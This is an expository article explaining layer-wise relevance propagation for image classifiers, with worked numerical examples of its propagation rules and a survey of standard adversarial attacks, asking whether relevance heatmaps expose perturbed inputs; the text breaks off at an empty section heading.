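# Layer-wise relevance propagation, and what its heatmaps show when an input has been adversarially perturbed

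## Explaining a single prediction, and what an adversarial perturbation is

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is a family of methods for explaining a single prediction of a neural network by passing the output score back through the layers until every input feature has a share of it. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced it for image classifiers, where the shares form a heatmap over the pixels. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make the network err. In a photograph, the change is often too faint for a person to notice. If someone alters a picture of a dog so that a network labels it "cat", a heatmap of that prediction might reveal the alteration, or it might look like an ordinary heatmap of a dog.

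### The parts of an image classifier

An image classifier receives one number per pixel (or three for a colour image, for red, green and blue) and passes them through layers of neurons to produce one score per class. Each neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and applies a simple non-linear function to the sum. A common choice is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), max(0, z), which keeps a positive sum z and replaces a negative one with zero. The function's output is the neuron's activation, which becomes an input to neurons in the next layer. Training sets the weights and biases, which then stay fixed, so only the activations differ from image to image.

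In a convolutional layer, neurons are arranged in grids. Each neuron receives input from only a small patch of the layer below, and all neurons in a grid share the same weights, so they detect the same pattern at different positions. Pooling layers shrink each grid by replacing each small block of activations with its average (average pooling) or its largest value (max pooling).

The last layer gives one number per class, the logit. The softmax function turns the logits z₁, …, zₖ into probabilities:

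pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₖ))

Logits of 4, 2 and 1 for "dog", "cat" and "car" become probabilities of about 84%, 11% and 4%. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 10 to all three does not change them. An image can therefore lose its "dog" label because the dog logit fell, or because the cat logit rose past it while the dog logit stayed the same. If only the cat logit moved, a heatmap that explains the dog logit alone will not show the change.

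### Sensitivity and contribution

The "importance" of a pixel can mean its sensitivity or its contribution. Sensitivity is how much the score would change if the pixel changed slightly. It is measured by the gradient, the list of partial derivatives of the score with respect to each pixel. Contribution is how much of the current score is due to the pixel. Methods that compute contributions, such as LRP, are called attribution methods.

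A linear classifier shows how much the two can differ. Suppose its input is three pixels with brightness between 0 (black) and 1 (white), and its score is f(x) = x₁ + 3x₂ − 4x₃, where a positive score means "dog".

| Pixel | Brightness | Weight (= gradient) | Contribution (weight × brightness) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 3 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0 | −4 | 0 |

The score is 1.4. Pixel 3 has the largest gradient but contributes nothing because it is black. More than half of the score comes from pixel 1, which has the smallest gradient. The contributions add up to the score, while the weights add up to zero whatever the image.

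Bach and colleagues decompose linear classifiers in this way, spreading any bias equally over the inputs. Positive shares are evidence for the class, and negative shares are evidence against it. They object to the gradient because its value at an image has no direct relationship to that image's score. In a non-linear network, the gradient points towards the nearest local optimum of the score. That optimum may lie on the same side of the decision boundary as the image, in which case the gradient is a poor guide to what separates the image from one on the boundary.

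Contribution is the less settled of the two notions because it depends on what the image is compared with. Multiplying weight by brightness compares the image with an all-black one, which scores zero in this example. Bach and colleagues also consider comparisons with a nearby undecided image, where f(x₀) = 0. For the three pixels above, the nearest such image in straight-line distance gives contributions of about 0.05, 0.48 and 0.86. These still add up to 1.4 before rounding, but pixel 3 now contributes the most, because brightening it is the most effective way to bring the score down to zero. The classifier doesn't determine which comparison to use, so two correct attribution methods can disagree about the same prediction.

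### Small changes, and how to measure them

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) gave the first account of adversarial examples in deep networks, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. Given an image x and a wrong label, they searched for the smallest change r that made the network assign that label to x + r while keeping all pixel values in the valid range. An exact solution is hard to compute, so they used an approximate optimiser, which found a visually close adversarial example for every image they tried. On handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1, changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced a network's accuracy to 0%. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 left accuracy at 51%, even though a person could hardly read the digits. Whether a perturbation is adversarial therefore depends much more on its direction than on its size. Many of the altered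 images also misled other networks, including some trained on different data.

Later work usually fixes a limit ε beforehand and calls a perturbation δ adversarial if its size is at most ε and the network classifies x correctly but x + δ wrongly. The two most common measures of size are the maximum norm, ‖δ‖∞, which is the largest change to any single value, and the Euclidean norm, ‖δ‖₂, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, add the number of altered pixels as a third measure and caution that none of the three matches human perception perfectly.

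The choice of norm affects whether a heatmap can locate a perturbation. A common limit for ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, is 4/255 in the maximum norm, which means that no value may change by more than four of the 256 brightness levels. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels holds 150,528 values. With brightness scaled from 0 to 1, changing every value by four levels gives a perturbation with a Euclidean length of about 6.1. Under a Euclidean limit of 6.1, an attacker could instead switch 37 values from 0 to 1, the equivalent of about a dozen pixels, and leave the rest of the image unchanged. A heatmap could point to those dozen pixels, but a four-level change across the whole image has no specific location for it to show.

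An attack can also be untargeted, in which case any wrong label counts as success, or targeted, in which case the network must give a label that the attacker chose in advance. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) point out in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* that an untargeted attack on ImageNet may only make the network mistake one breed of sled dog for another. They therefore also targeted the class that the network had rated least likely, to produce errors such as labelling a dog as an aeroplane. The two kinds of error would probably leave different traces on a heatmap, because two breeds of dog share most of their visible features.

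Attackers also differ in what they know. White-box attackers have the network's weights and can compute gradients, while black-box attackers see only its outputs. Black-box attackers can sometimes train a substitute network, attack that, and use the resulting perturbations against the original.

### The common attacks

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) moves every pixel by the full allowance ε in whichever direction raises the loss J, the measure of error that training minimises:

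x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y))

where y is the correct label. It costs one gradient computation. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, devised it from an argument about linear models: if the weights have average magnitude m and there are n inputs, the attack shifts the score by εmn. The shift grows with n while no single pixel changes by more than ε. At 150,528 inputs and ε = 4/255, it comes to some 2,360 times the average weight.

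On the three-pixel classifier the attack is easy to follow by hand, although with so few inputs it needs a large allowance. With ε = 0.2 the brightnesses go from 0.8, 0.2 and 0 to 0.6, 0 and 0.2. The score drops from 1.4 to −0.2, and the label is gone. The contributions, which were 0.8, 0.6 and 0, are now 0.6, 0 and −0.8. The gradient is 1, 3 and −4, exactly as before. A gradient map of this classifier could never show the attack, while a map of contributions does. (In a deep network the gradient changes as well, because the perturbation switches some ReLUs on or off.)

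The basic iterative method (BIM) of Kurakin and colleagues repeats the FGSM step with a small step size and clips the image after every step so that no pixel differs from its original value by more than ε. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made standard a form of projected gradient descent (PGD) that runs the same procedure from random starting points within the allowed region. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 starting points around each of five test images and found final losses so tightly clustered that they conjectured no other gradient-based attack would do much better.

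Carlini and Wagner's attack searches for the smallest perturbation that produces the target label, whereas FGSM and PGD work within a fixed limit on the perturbation's size. In the notation of *A Survey on Adversarial Attacks for Malware Analysis* (2021), it minimises the distance D(x, x + δ) subject to C(x + δ) = t, where C gives the network's label and t is the target. Carlini and Wagner built one version for each of their three measures of size, and could make Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, misclassify images by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel.

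The one-pixel attack, at the opposite extreme, changes a single pixel by any amount. *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* (Su, Vargas and Sakurai, 2017) searches for the pixel's position and colour with differential evolution, an optimiser that repeatedly combines candidate solutions and keeps the better ones. The search needs only the network's output probabilities. The attack changed the predicted label of 16% of the ImageNet test images on AlexNet, and of 23% to 35% of images on three networks for CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32-pixel images in ten classes.

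### Attackers who know the defence

All of these attacks target only the classifier. An adaptive attacker also knows which defence or explanation is in use and designs the perturbation against it. Defensive distillation, the standard cautionary example, trains a second network on the softened output probabilities of a first. It cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) traced this drop to distillation inflating the logits, which makes an unmodified attack fail. They scaled the logits back down, made two other minor changes to a standard attack, and obtained the label they wanted on 96.4% of handwritten digits, which showed that the distilled network was about as vulnerable as an undefended one.

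The same worry applies to heatmaps. If a heatmap exposes FGSM perturbations, this shows only that it works against attackers who did not know it would be inspected. An attacker who does know can add a constraint on the heatmap when searching for δ.

### How vulnerable classifiers remain

An adversary can often reduce a classifier trained without regard to attacks to random guessing, even where it otherwise outperforms people, according to *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019). The main remedy is adversarial training, which Mądry and colleagues formulate as a min-max problem. For each training image, PGD finds the perturbation with the highest loss, and training then adjusts the weights to lower that loss. Their best CIFAR-10 network of 2017 was 46% accurate under their strongest attacks.

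The figures have improved since, but the problem remains. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compiles results for 186 hardened models under AutoAttack, a standard battery of four attacks. The best CIFAR-10 model classifies 93.6% of clean images correctly and 75.3% under attack, at a limit of 8/255. The 30 ImageNet models average 73.1% on clean images and 46.7% under attack at 4/255. Their clean accuracy is about 8.5 percentage points lower than that of ordinary versions of the same architectures. The collection ends with models from 2024, so newer ones may do somewhat better.

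*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results for four strong ImageNet models. Under AutoAttack at 4/255, the accuracy of the most robust, a transformer named Swin-L, fell from 79.7% to 62.3%, so it misclassified more than a fifth of the images it had previously classified correctly. The least robust, a ResNet-101, fell from 71.0% to 42.2%. Reznik and colleagues also generated images on which pairs of these networks disagreed and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. People mostly agreed with one another, but each network matched their choices only about half the time, which is chance. These images were not small perturbations of photographs, but the result is a reason not to assume that a hardened network relies on what a person would. *Position* (2025), a paper on adversarial attacks against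 language models, describes progress as slow even on the "toy" problem of small perturbations.

### The heatmap of a misclassified image

A perturbed photograph of a dog still shows the dog even though the network's output has changed, and it is not obvious which of these a heatmap should reflect. The three-pixel classifier suggests that contributions should shift when the score does. But a cat logit may rise just above a dog logit that has barely changed. Much of the evidence for "dog" is then still in the image, and a heatmap that still highlights the animal is not necessarily wrong. *Explainable AI for Inspecting Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (Klawikowska, Mikołajczyk and Grochowski, 2020) examines whether LRP heatmaps can reveal an attack that the naked eye misses. Researchers have given conflicting answers to the more general questions of whether the heatmap should differ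 from the original's when a network misclassifies a perturbed image, and whether it does.

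## How a prediction is passed back from the output to the pixels

Whether perturbing an image changes its heatmap depends partly on the formula used to compute the heatmap. Bach and colleagues defined LRP as a set of constraints, without settling on one formula. Their paper gives several, and other researchers have since added more, so the same image can have different LRP heatmaps. The simplest formula, now called LRP-0, is enough to show how the method works and where it has problems.

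### The constraints

LRP requires a classifier that computes its output in layers, starting with the pixels and ending with a real-valued score f(x). It gives every neuron in every layer a relevance. The main constraint is conservation, which means that the relevances in each layer add up to the score:

f(x) = … = Σ R⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾ = Σ R⁽ˡ⁾ = … = Σ R⁽¹⁾

R⁽ˡ⁾ stands for the relevances in layer l, and the pixel relevances R⁽¹⁾ make up the relevance map. Conservation is still central to how researchers define LRP. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, lists it as the axiom that LRP must satisfy.

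A heatmap can satisfy conservation and still be meaningless, as Bach and colleagues show with a counterexample. They split a linear classifier's score among the inputs in proportion to the absolute size of their contributions. The shares add up to the score, but they all have the same sign as the score. After the FGSM attack on the three-pixel classifier, the contributions were 0.6, 0 and −0.8, and the score was −0.2. This rule turns the contributions into about −0.09, 0 and −0.11, so pixel 1, the only evidence left for "dog", counts as evidence against it. Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2016), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, also call for criteria beyond conservation, such as the ratio of positive to negative scores and how a pixel's score relates to its effect on the output.

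Bach and colleagues therefore adopt a stricter form of conservation that applies to each neuron separately. Relevance travels backwards along the network's connections in messages, where Rᵢ←ₖ is the amount that neuron k passes down to its input i. The messages have to meet two conditions:

Rᵢ = Σₖ Rᵢ←ₖ (a neuron's relevance is the sum of the messages it receives from above)

Rₖ = Σᵢ Rᵢ←ₖ (a neuron passes all of its relevance on to its inputs)

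Total relevance is therefore conserved between layers, because the messages between two layers add up to the upper layer's total relevance when grouped by sender and to the lower layer's total when grouped by receiver.

Many formulas meet both conditions, including some that make little sense, such as one where a neuron sends all of its relevance to an arbitrary input. Bach and colleagues mention an optional third constraint: when a neuron's relevance and its summed input are both positive, an input that contributes more to that sum should never receive a smaller message than one that contributes less. This constraint restricts the order of the messages but still doesn't determine their values.

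### The basic rule

During prediction, neuron i adds aᵢwᵢₖ to the input of neuron k, where aᵢ is its activation and wᵢₖ the weight of the connection. LRP-0 sends relevance back in the same proportions:

Rᵢ←ₖ = (aᵢwᵢₖ / Σₕ aₕwₕₖ) · Rₖ

The fractions for a neuron k add up to 1, so it passes on exactly the relevance it has. *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* (2025) expresses the same property with matrices. If each column holds the fractions for one neuron, a method conserves relevance when every column sums to 1.

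The activation function doesn't appear in the rule. It affects how active neuron k is, and so how much relevance k receives from the layer above, but once Rₖ is known, only the weighted inputs determine how it is passed down. LRP therefore works even with activation functions that have no derivative.

Layer-wise relevance propagation starts at the output by setting the relevance of the class being explained to that class's logit and the relevance of every other class to zero (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017, *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*). It does not use the softmax probabilities.

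### A worked example

Consider a network with three inputs, two hidden neurons, two classes A and B, and no biases. The inputs are pixel values that have been rescaled, so they may exceed 1. For x = (1.1, 1.0, 1.0), the forward pass is:

h₁ = ReLU(3x₁ + 2x₂ − 4x₃) = ReLU(3.3 + 2.0 − 4.0) = 1.3

h₂ = ReLU(2x₁ + 3x₂ − 4x₃) = ReLU(2.2 + 3.0 − 4.0) = 1.2

A = 3h₁ + 2h₂ = 3.9 + 2.4 = 6.3

B = 2h₁ + 3h₂ = 2.6 + 3.6 = 6.2

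The network chooses class A by a margin of 0.1. To explain that choice, A starts with a relevance of 6.3 and B with zero. Of A's score, 3.9 came through h₁ and 2.4 through h₂, so the hidden relevances are

R(h₁) = (3.9 / 6.3) × 6.3 = 3.9

R(h₂) = (2.4 / 6.3) × 6.3 = 2.4

Each hidden neuron then divides its relevance among the three pixels:

| Pixel | Message from h₁ | Message from h₂ | Relevance |
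| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x₁ | (3.3 / 1.3) × 3.9 = 9.9 | (2.2 / 1.2) × 2.4 = 4.4 | 14.3 |
| x₂ | (2.0 / 1.3) × 3.9 = 6.0 | (3.0 / 1.2) × 2.4 = 6.0 | 12.0 |
| x₃ | (−4.0 / 1.3) × 3.9 = −12.0 | (−4.0 / 1.2) × 2.4 = −8.0 | −20.0 |
| Sum | 3.9 | 2.4 | 6.3 |

The columns show that each hidden neuron passes on all of its relevance, and the pixel relevances add up to the score of 6.3. For class B, the same procedure starts from a score of 6.2 and gives pixel relevances of 13.2, 13.0 and −20.0.

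Software handles a whole layer at once. *Tutorial* (Montavon, 2016), a guide to programming LRP, does this in four steps: compute each upper neuron's summed input, divide its relevance by that sum, carry the quotients back through the weights, and multiply the results by the lower activations. In the example, the sums are 1.3 and 1.2, and the quotients are 3 and 2. Carrying the quotients back through the weights gives 13, 12 and −20, and multiplying these by the pixel values gives relevances of 14.3, 12.0 and −20.0.

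The numbers 13, 12 and −20 are also the gradient of A with respect to the pixels. More generally, Ancona and colleagues prove that when ReLU is the network's only non-linearity, the basic rule, apart from a small stabilising constant, gives the same result as multiplying the gradient by the input. LRP-0 therefore compares the image with an input of zeros, as the contributions in the three-pixel classifier do. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) makes the same point. A value of zero does not always mean black. In Montavon's digit example, −1 is black and 1 is white, so a pixel with the value zero, which gets no relevance under this rule, would be mid-grey.

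### Negative relevance

Pixel 3 has a relevance of −20, more than three times the size of the score being explained. Because of the fractions in the rule, an input whose contribution has the opposite sign to a neuron's total receives a message with the opposite sign to that neuron's relevance. Pixel 3 lowers the totals of both hidden neurons, and both have positive relevance for A, so both of its messages are negative. If a hidden neuron had negative relevance, an input that lowered its total would receive a positive message and count in favour of the class.

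Large positive and negative relevances can cancel to leave a small score. Pixels 1 and 2 have a combined relevance of 26.3 and pixel 3 has a relevance of −20, which leaves A at 6.3. A pixel's relevance can differ from the amount by which the score would fall without that pixel, because LRP-0 takes the current pattern of active and inactive neurons as given, while removing a pixel can change it. Setting pixel 1 to zero switches off both hidden neurons, so A falls by only 6.3, to zero, although the pixel's relevance is 14.3. The same happens with pixel 2. Setting pixel 3 to zero raises A by 20, to 26.3, which matches its relevance.

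### Small denominators

The rule divides by a neuron's summed input, and Bach and colleagues warn that the messages can grow without limit as that sum approaches zero. One of the modified rules they propose as a remedy adds a small constant to the denominator. In *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, Nyiri and Gibaru (2025) blame small denominators for poor maps in practice. They trained a network with three fully connected layers on handwritten digits against uneven grey backgrounds. It reached 91% accuracy on validation images, but they found LRP-0's highest-ranked pixels unconvincing. They were also disappointed with the maps for VGG16, a much deeper network trained on ImageNet.

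Ancona and colleagues show that the activation function affects whether dividing a neuron's relevance by its summed input is dangerous when that input is near zero. A ReLU neuron's relevance is proportional to its activation, so it shrinks along with the summed input and the quotient stays finite. The same is true of tanh, which is also zero at zero. The sigmoid function returns 0.5 for an input of zero, so the quotient can become enormous. In their tests on handwritten digits, the sigmoid network's relevance was concentrated on a few pixels, and they suspect that these large quotients were the reason.

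Division by a small number therefore can't fully explain noisy maps of a ReLU network such as VGG16. But a barely active neuron can have a large effect. Suppose pixel 1 in the example falls from 1.1 to 0.67. The activation of h₁ drops to 0.01 and its relevance for A to 0.03, yet it passes messages of 6.03, 6 and −12 to the pixels. If pixel 1 falls by another 0.01, h₁ switches off and passes nothing. This lowers the score for A only from 0.71 to 0.64, but changes the relevance of pixel 3 from −20 to −8.

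### Biases

The example has no biases, but most real networks do, and a bias is part of a neuron's summed input without belonging to any pixel. If the denominator includes the bias bₖ, so that the full sum is zₖ, the messages from neuron k add up to

Σᵢ Rᵢ←ₖ = Rₖ · (1 − bₖ / zₖ)

Suppose a bias supplied 0.3 of h₁'s activation of 1.3. The neuron's inputs would then receive 3.0 of its 3.9 units of relevance, and the bias would absorb the other 0.9. If the bias were −0.7 instead, the inputs would have to contribute 2.0 to produce the same activation, and they would receive 6.0 units of relevance, 2.1 more than the neuron had.

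Leaving the bias out of the denominator restores exact conservation but can reverse the signs of the inputs' relevance. If the inputs' contributions to a neuron add up to −0.2 and a bias of 1.5 makes it active, dividing by −0.2 gives negative relevance to the inputs that helped activate it. Arras, Horn and colleagues (2017), in *What is relevant in a text document?*, instead add an equal share of the bias to each input's contribution. This conserves the total relevance but gives some to inputs that contributed nothing.

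In practice, the biases often keep their share of the relevance. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) notes that the input relevances then sum to the logit only if all biases are zero, and suggests setting the biases to zero to check that an implementation is correct. When a heatmap's total differs from the logit, the biases are therefore an obvious thing to check before suspecting an error or an attack.

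### What Bach and colleagues tested

Bach and colleagues first applied LRP to bag-of-words models, older image classifiers that count how often typical small patches occur in an image. They trained one on artificial images to detect polygons, with circles as distractors. For the topmost step of this model, they used a Taylor expansion instead of LRP. Pixels near polygons received positive scores, pixels near circles received weakly negative scores, and empty areas received scores close to zero, although the training labels did not indicate where the shapes were.

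On photographs from PASCAL VOC 2009, a benchmark of everyday objects, the maps were less tidy. Faces and hands were evidence for "person". Blue sky seemed to count towards "aeroplane", while the tails of the aeroplanes consistently got negative scores. In one picture of a cat, wood and plaster with a fur-like texture also got positive scores. An LRP map does not necessarily outline the object, because the classifier may rely on the surroundings.

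The most detailed tests used MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and neural networks with up to 99.2% accuracy. The heatmaps were computed with the basic rule, without a stabilising constant. They showed the blank space at the top of an open "4" as strong evidence for "4" and as evidence against "9", which would have a stroke there. Networks with ReLU and tanh neurons produced similar heatmaps.

Bach and colleagues then checked the maps by flipping pixels, which means multiplying their values (from −1 for white to 1 for black) by −1. The score of the correct class fell quickly when they flipped the pixels with the highest relevance first, and much more slowly when they began with pixels whose relevance was close to zero. They also computed maps of threes for the class "8" and flipped the most negative pixels, and the network eventually classified the digits as eights. Turning fours into nines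 worked less well and left a noisy blob on top of a stick. This is the closest the paper comes to an adversarial attack, though the changes are easy to see. The results support the ranking of the pixels more than the exact relevance values, and Bach and colleagues concede that digits are a favourable case, since people and networks probably recognise them in similar ways.

For the last experiment, Bach and colleagues took a ready-made ImageNet network and used modified rules instead of LRP-0. The maps highlighted a rooster's comb and the rim and handle of an espresso cup. For a tabby cat, they highlighted the fur, but also the road surface beneath the cat, which had a similar colour and texture. The busy wallpaper behind a table lamp received little relevance, so the maps were not simply tracing edges. The maps were uninformative for two pictures of toilet paper, which the network had barely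 recognised. The evidence was visual inspection of a few examples. The researchers acknowledge that it was unclear how to judge a heatmap beyond that, and offer pixel flipping as a starting point.

### From numbers to colours

There are several ways to turn a relevance map, which is a grid of positive and negative numbers, into a picture. A colour image has three relevances per pixel, one per colour channel, which Montavon adds together, so a pixel with +5 in one channel, −5 in another and 0 in the third will look irrelevant. The usual next step is to divide every value by the largest absolute value in the map, so that they all lie between −1 and 1. A colour scale then assigns each value a colour. Bach and colleagues used green for values near zero, yellow and red for positive ones and blue for negative ones. Ancona and colleagues describe a simpler convention, in which red marks evidence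 for the class and blue marks evidence against it.

Dividing by the largest absolute value hides how large the relevances were. In the example network, halving all three inputs halves the score for A to 3.15 and the relevances to 7.15, 6 and −10, but the normalised map is still 0.715, 0.6 and −1. A single extreme value can also make the rest of a map fade. If one pixel had a relevance of 200, pixel 1's 14.3 would become 0.07 and be almost invisible.

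Bach and colleagues point out that normalising each image separately assumes that the image contains something the classifier recognises. If it doesn't, weak and meaningless scores get the strongest colours. They recommend dividing by the maximum over a set of images when relative sizes matter. An original image and its perturbed copy also need a shared scale, because otherwise a change in colour may only reflect a change in the maximum. Nyiri and Gibaru distrust heatmaps because they depend on such settings, and instead show which pixels are in the top 1%, 5% or 10% by relevance. This avoids the choice of colours but discards the relevance values.

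Even on a common scale, the difference that decides a prediction may be hard to see. The maps for classes A and B of the example network differ by 1.1 at pixel 1, by 1.0 at pixel 2 and not at all at pixel 3. On a colour scale with a maximum of 20, the first two differences are each about a twentieth of the range from zero to full colour.

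## The propagation rules for image networks

Under LRP-0, pixel 3 of the example network has a relevance of −20 even though the score is only 6.3, and a barely active neuron can send out messages hundreds of times larger than its own relevance. The other propagation rules change the fraction that divides a neuron's relevance among its inputs, mostly to reduce these effects. The rest of the procedure stays the same, so one backward pass can use a different rule in every layer. Samek and colleagues concluded in 2016 that no single rule works equally well for all models and datasets. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* treats the rule for each layer as a design choice that researchers should justify.

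### Why LRP-0 equals gradient times input

Koenen and Wright (2023), in *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight*, credit gradient times input to Shrikumar and colleagues. Its match with LRP-0 in ReLU networks, which Ancona and colleagues proved, takes only a few lines to derive. Suppose that in some layer the relevance of every neuron k is its activation times the derivative of the score with respect to that activation:

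Rₖ = aₖ · ∂f/∂aₖ

This is true at the output, where the relevance is the score itself and the derivative is 1. For a neuron i one layer below, LRP-0 gives

Rᵢ = Σₖ (aᵢwᵢₖ / zₖ) · aₖ · ∂f/∂aₖ

where zₖ is the summed input of neuron k, including any bias. If k is an active ReLU neuron, aₖ equals zₖ and the two cancel. If k is inactive, it has no relevance to pass on. By the chain rule, what remains is

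Rᵢ = aᵢ · Σₖ wᵢₖ · ∂f/∂aₖ = aᵢ · ∂f/∂aᵢ (summing over the active neurons)

The relation therefore also holds in the lower layer, and repeating the step extends it down to the pixels. The two maps are identical even if the network has biases.

Because of this link to gradient times input, anyone can compute LRP-0 with ordinary deep-learning software. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* extends the link to the epsilon rule in ReLU networks without biases, where it holds closely as long as epsilon is small. If LRP-0 and gradient times input agree about a perturbed image, the agreement isn't independent evidence, because the two are the same method. And if a study finds that "LRP" fails some test, the result may not apply to z-plus or a composite. LRP-0 also shares the gradient's weaknesses, including its sudden jumps when a ReLU switches on or off. The rules below can be seen as deliberate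 changes to the gradient, and *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) describes LRP as a family of methods that modify gradients during the backward pass.

### The epsilon rule

The epsilon rule adds a small positive constant to the size of the denominator:

Rᵢ←ₖ = aᵢwᵢₖ / (zₖ + ε · sign(zₖ)) · Rₖ

The factor sign(zₖ) ensures that ε moves the denominator away from zero. Some papers leave it out, including the review *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020). Omitting it is harmless for an active ReLU neuron, whose sum is positive, but a neuron with a sum of −0.1 and an ε of 0.1 would have a denominator of zero.

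*White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) describes a larger ε as leaving relevance only on the stronger connections. More exactly, ε shrinks all the messages from one neuron by the same factor, |zₖ| / (|zₖ| + ε). This barely changes the messages from a neuron with a large sum but greatly reduces those from a neuron whose inputs nearly cancel. In the earlier case where pixel 1 fell to 0.67 and left h₁ barely active, an ε of 0.1 in the hidden layer cuts the messages from h₁ from 6.03, 6 and −12 to 0.55, 0.55 and −1.09. When h₁ then switches off, the relevance of pixel 3 moves from −7.3 to −6.1, instead of from −20 to −8.

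The rule does not conserve relevance, because ε absorbs some of what each neuron would otherwise pass on. For the original input, an ε of 0.1 in both layers leaves 5.75 of the 6.3 units, and an ε of 1 leaves only 3.03. Yet the map for an ε of 1 would look the same as for LRP-0, because dividing it by its largest absolute value gives 0.72, 0.60 and −1, which are practically the LRP-0 values. The rule cannot resolve the conflict between the contributions of pixels 1, 2 and 3, since both hidden neurons are well above zero. The effect of a given ε also depends on the scale of the network's activations and scores. If they were all a hundred times larger, ε would have to be as well to have the same effect.

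### The gamma and z-plus rules

The gamma rule strengthens the positive weights. With w⁺ for the positive part of a weight, which is zero if the weight is negative, the rule is

Rᵢ←ₖ = aᵢ(wᵢₖ + γwᵢₖ⁺) / Σₕ aₕ(wₕₖ + γwₕₖ⁺) · Rₖ

LRP-γ reduces the large opposing relevances that LRP-0 produces when a neuron's inputs nearly cancel. With γ = 1, positive weights count double. The contributions to h₁ change from 3.3, 2.0 and −4.0 to 6.6, 4.0 and −4.0, so the denominator rises from 1.3 to 6.6. All messages from h₁ shrink in magnitude, the negative one most. The rule conserves relevance, apart from any share that goes to biases. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) calls it particularly robust and recommends it for the convolutions in the lower layers.

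The strength of the counter-evidence now depends on γ, which the user chooses. Pixel 3 has a relevance of −20 at γ = 0, −9.78 at γ = 0.25 and −3.86 at γ = 1. The rule also assumes that activations are not negative, which is true after a ReLU, but it can fail at the output, where a logit may be negative. For example, if a logit of −1 comes from contributions of 3 and −4, setting γ to 1/3 changes them to 4 and −4, and the denominator becomes zero.

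As γ grows without limit, only the positive contributions count. This is the z-plus rule:

Rᵢ←ₖ = aᵢwᵢₖ⁺ / Σₕ aₕwₕₖ⁺ · Rₖ

In the example, h₁ divides its relevance of 3.9 between pixels 1 and 2 in the ratio 3.3 to 2.0, and h₂ divides its 2.4 in the ratio 2.2 to 3.0. Pixel 3 gets nothing from either. Every fraction lies between 0 and 1, so no message can exceed the relevance of the neuron that sends it, and a map that starts from a positive score has no negative values. z-plus is therefore the most stable of these rules and produces smooth maps. Researchers have also derived it from a Taylor expansion of each neuron, and Samek and colleagues point out that a separate method, Excitation Backprop, uses the same formula. However, z-plus discards all counter-evidence, and using it in every layer gives maps that may hardly depend on the class explained.

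### The alpha-beta rule

The alpha-beta rule also separates positive from negative contributions, but keeps both:

Rᵢ←ₖ = (α · (aᵢwᵢₖ)⁺ / Σₕ (aₕwₕₖ)⁺ − β · (aᵢwᵢₖ)⁻ / Σₕ (aₕwₕₖ)⁻) · Rₖ, with α − β = 1 and β ≥ 0

A neuron with relevance Rₖ sends αRₖ to the inputs that excite it and −βRₖ to those that inhibit it. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) calls the negative part "counter-relevance". With α = 1 and β = 0, this becomes the z-plus rule. Samek and colleagues prefer α = 2 and β = 1 because the heatmaps are sharp and good-looking but can still show contradicting evidence.

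Because the two sums are separate, positive and negative contributions can't cancel in a denominator. But the separation also makes the total negative relevance a poor measure of how strong the inhibition is. Pixel 3 is the only inhibiting input to each hidden neuron, so with β = 1 it receives exactly −3.9 from h₁ and −2.4 from h₂. It would receive the same amounts if its weights were −0.1 and the hidden relevances were unchanged.

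Conservation also requires every neuron to receive both positive and negative contributions. In the output layer of the example, both contributions to A are positive, so the β term has no negative contributions to work with, and α = 2 would double the total to 12.6. A sensible implementation falls back on LRP-0 there, as the alpha-beta figures below assume.

Another difficulty is that the absolute total of relevance can grow with depth. With α = 2 and β = 1, the absolute sizes of the messages a neuron sends add up to three times its relevance. Positive and negative messages that arrive at the same neuron partly cancel, but in the worst case, with no cancellation, ten layers could multiply the absolute total by 3¹⁰, or 59,049, while the net total stayed the same. This may be why *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* reports good maps with these values for CaffeNet,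 a fairly shallow ImageNet classifier, and more stable ones with α = 1 and β = 0 for the deeper GoogleNet.

The sign in front of β varies between papers. Samek and colleagues and *EVO-LRP* (2025) use a minus sign. Koenen and Wright, like Nyiri and Gibaru, use a plus sign and require α + β = 1, so they write the usual setting as α = 2 and β = −1. Mayor-Torres, Medina-DeVilliers and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of Interpretability for Deep Learning algorithms in EEG Emotion Recognition*, use a plus sign with α = 2 and β = 1. This is probably a slip, because taken literally it would triple the total relevance at every layer.

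The sign convention can hide a real difference in method. Nyiri and Gibaru also test α = 0.5 and β = 0.5 in their notation. With the minus sign, this is β = −0.5, which violates the constraint β ≥ 0 and treats evidence against a class as evidence for it. Pixel 3 in the example would receive +3.15, half of the total score.

### Rules for the pixel layer

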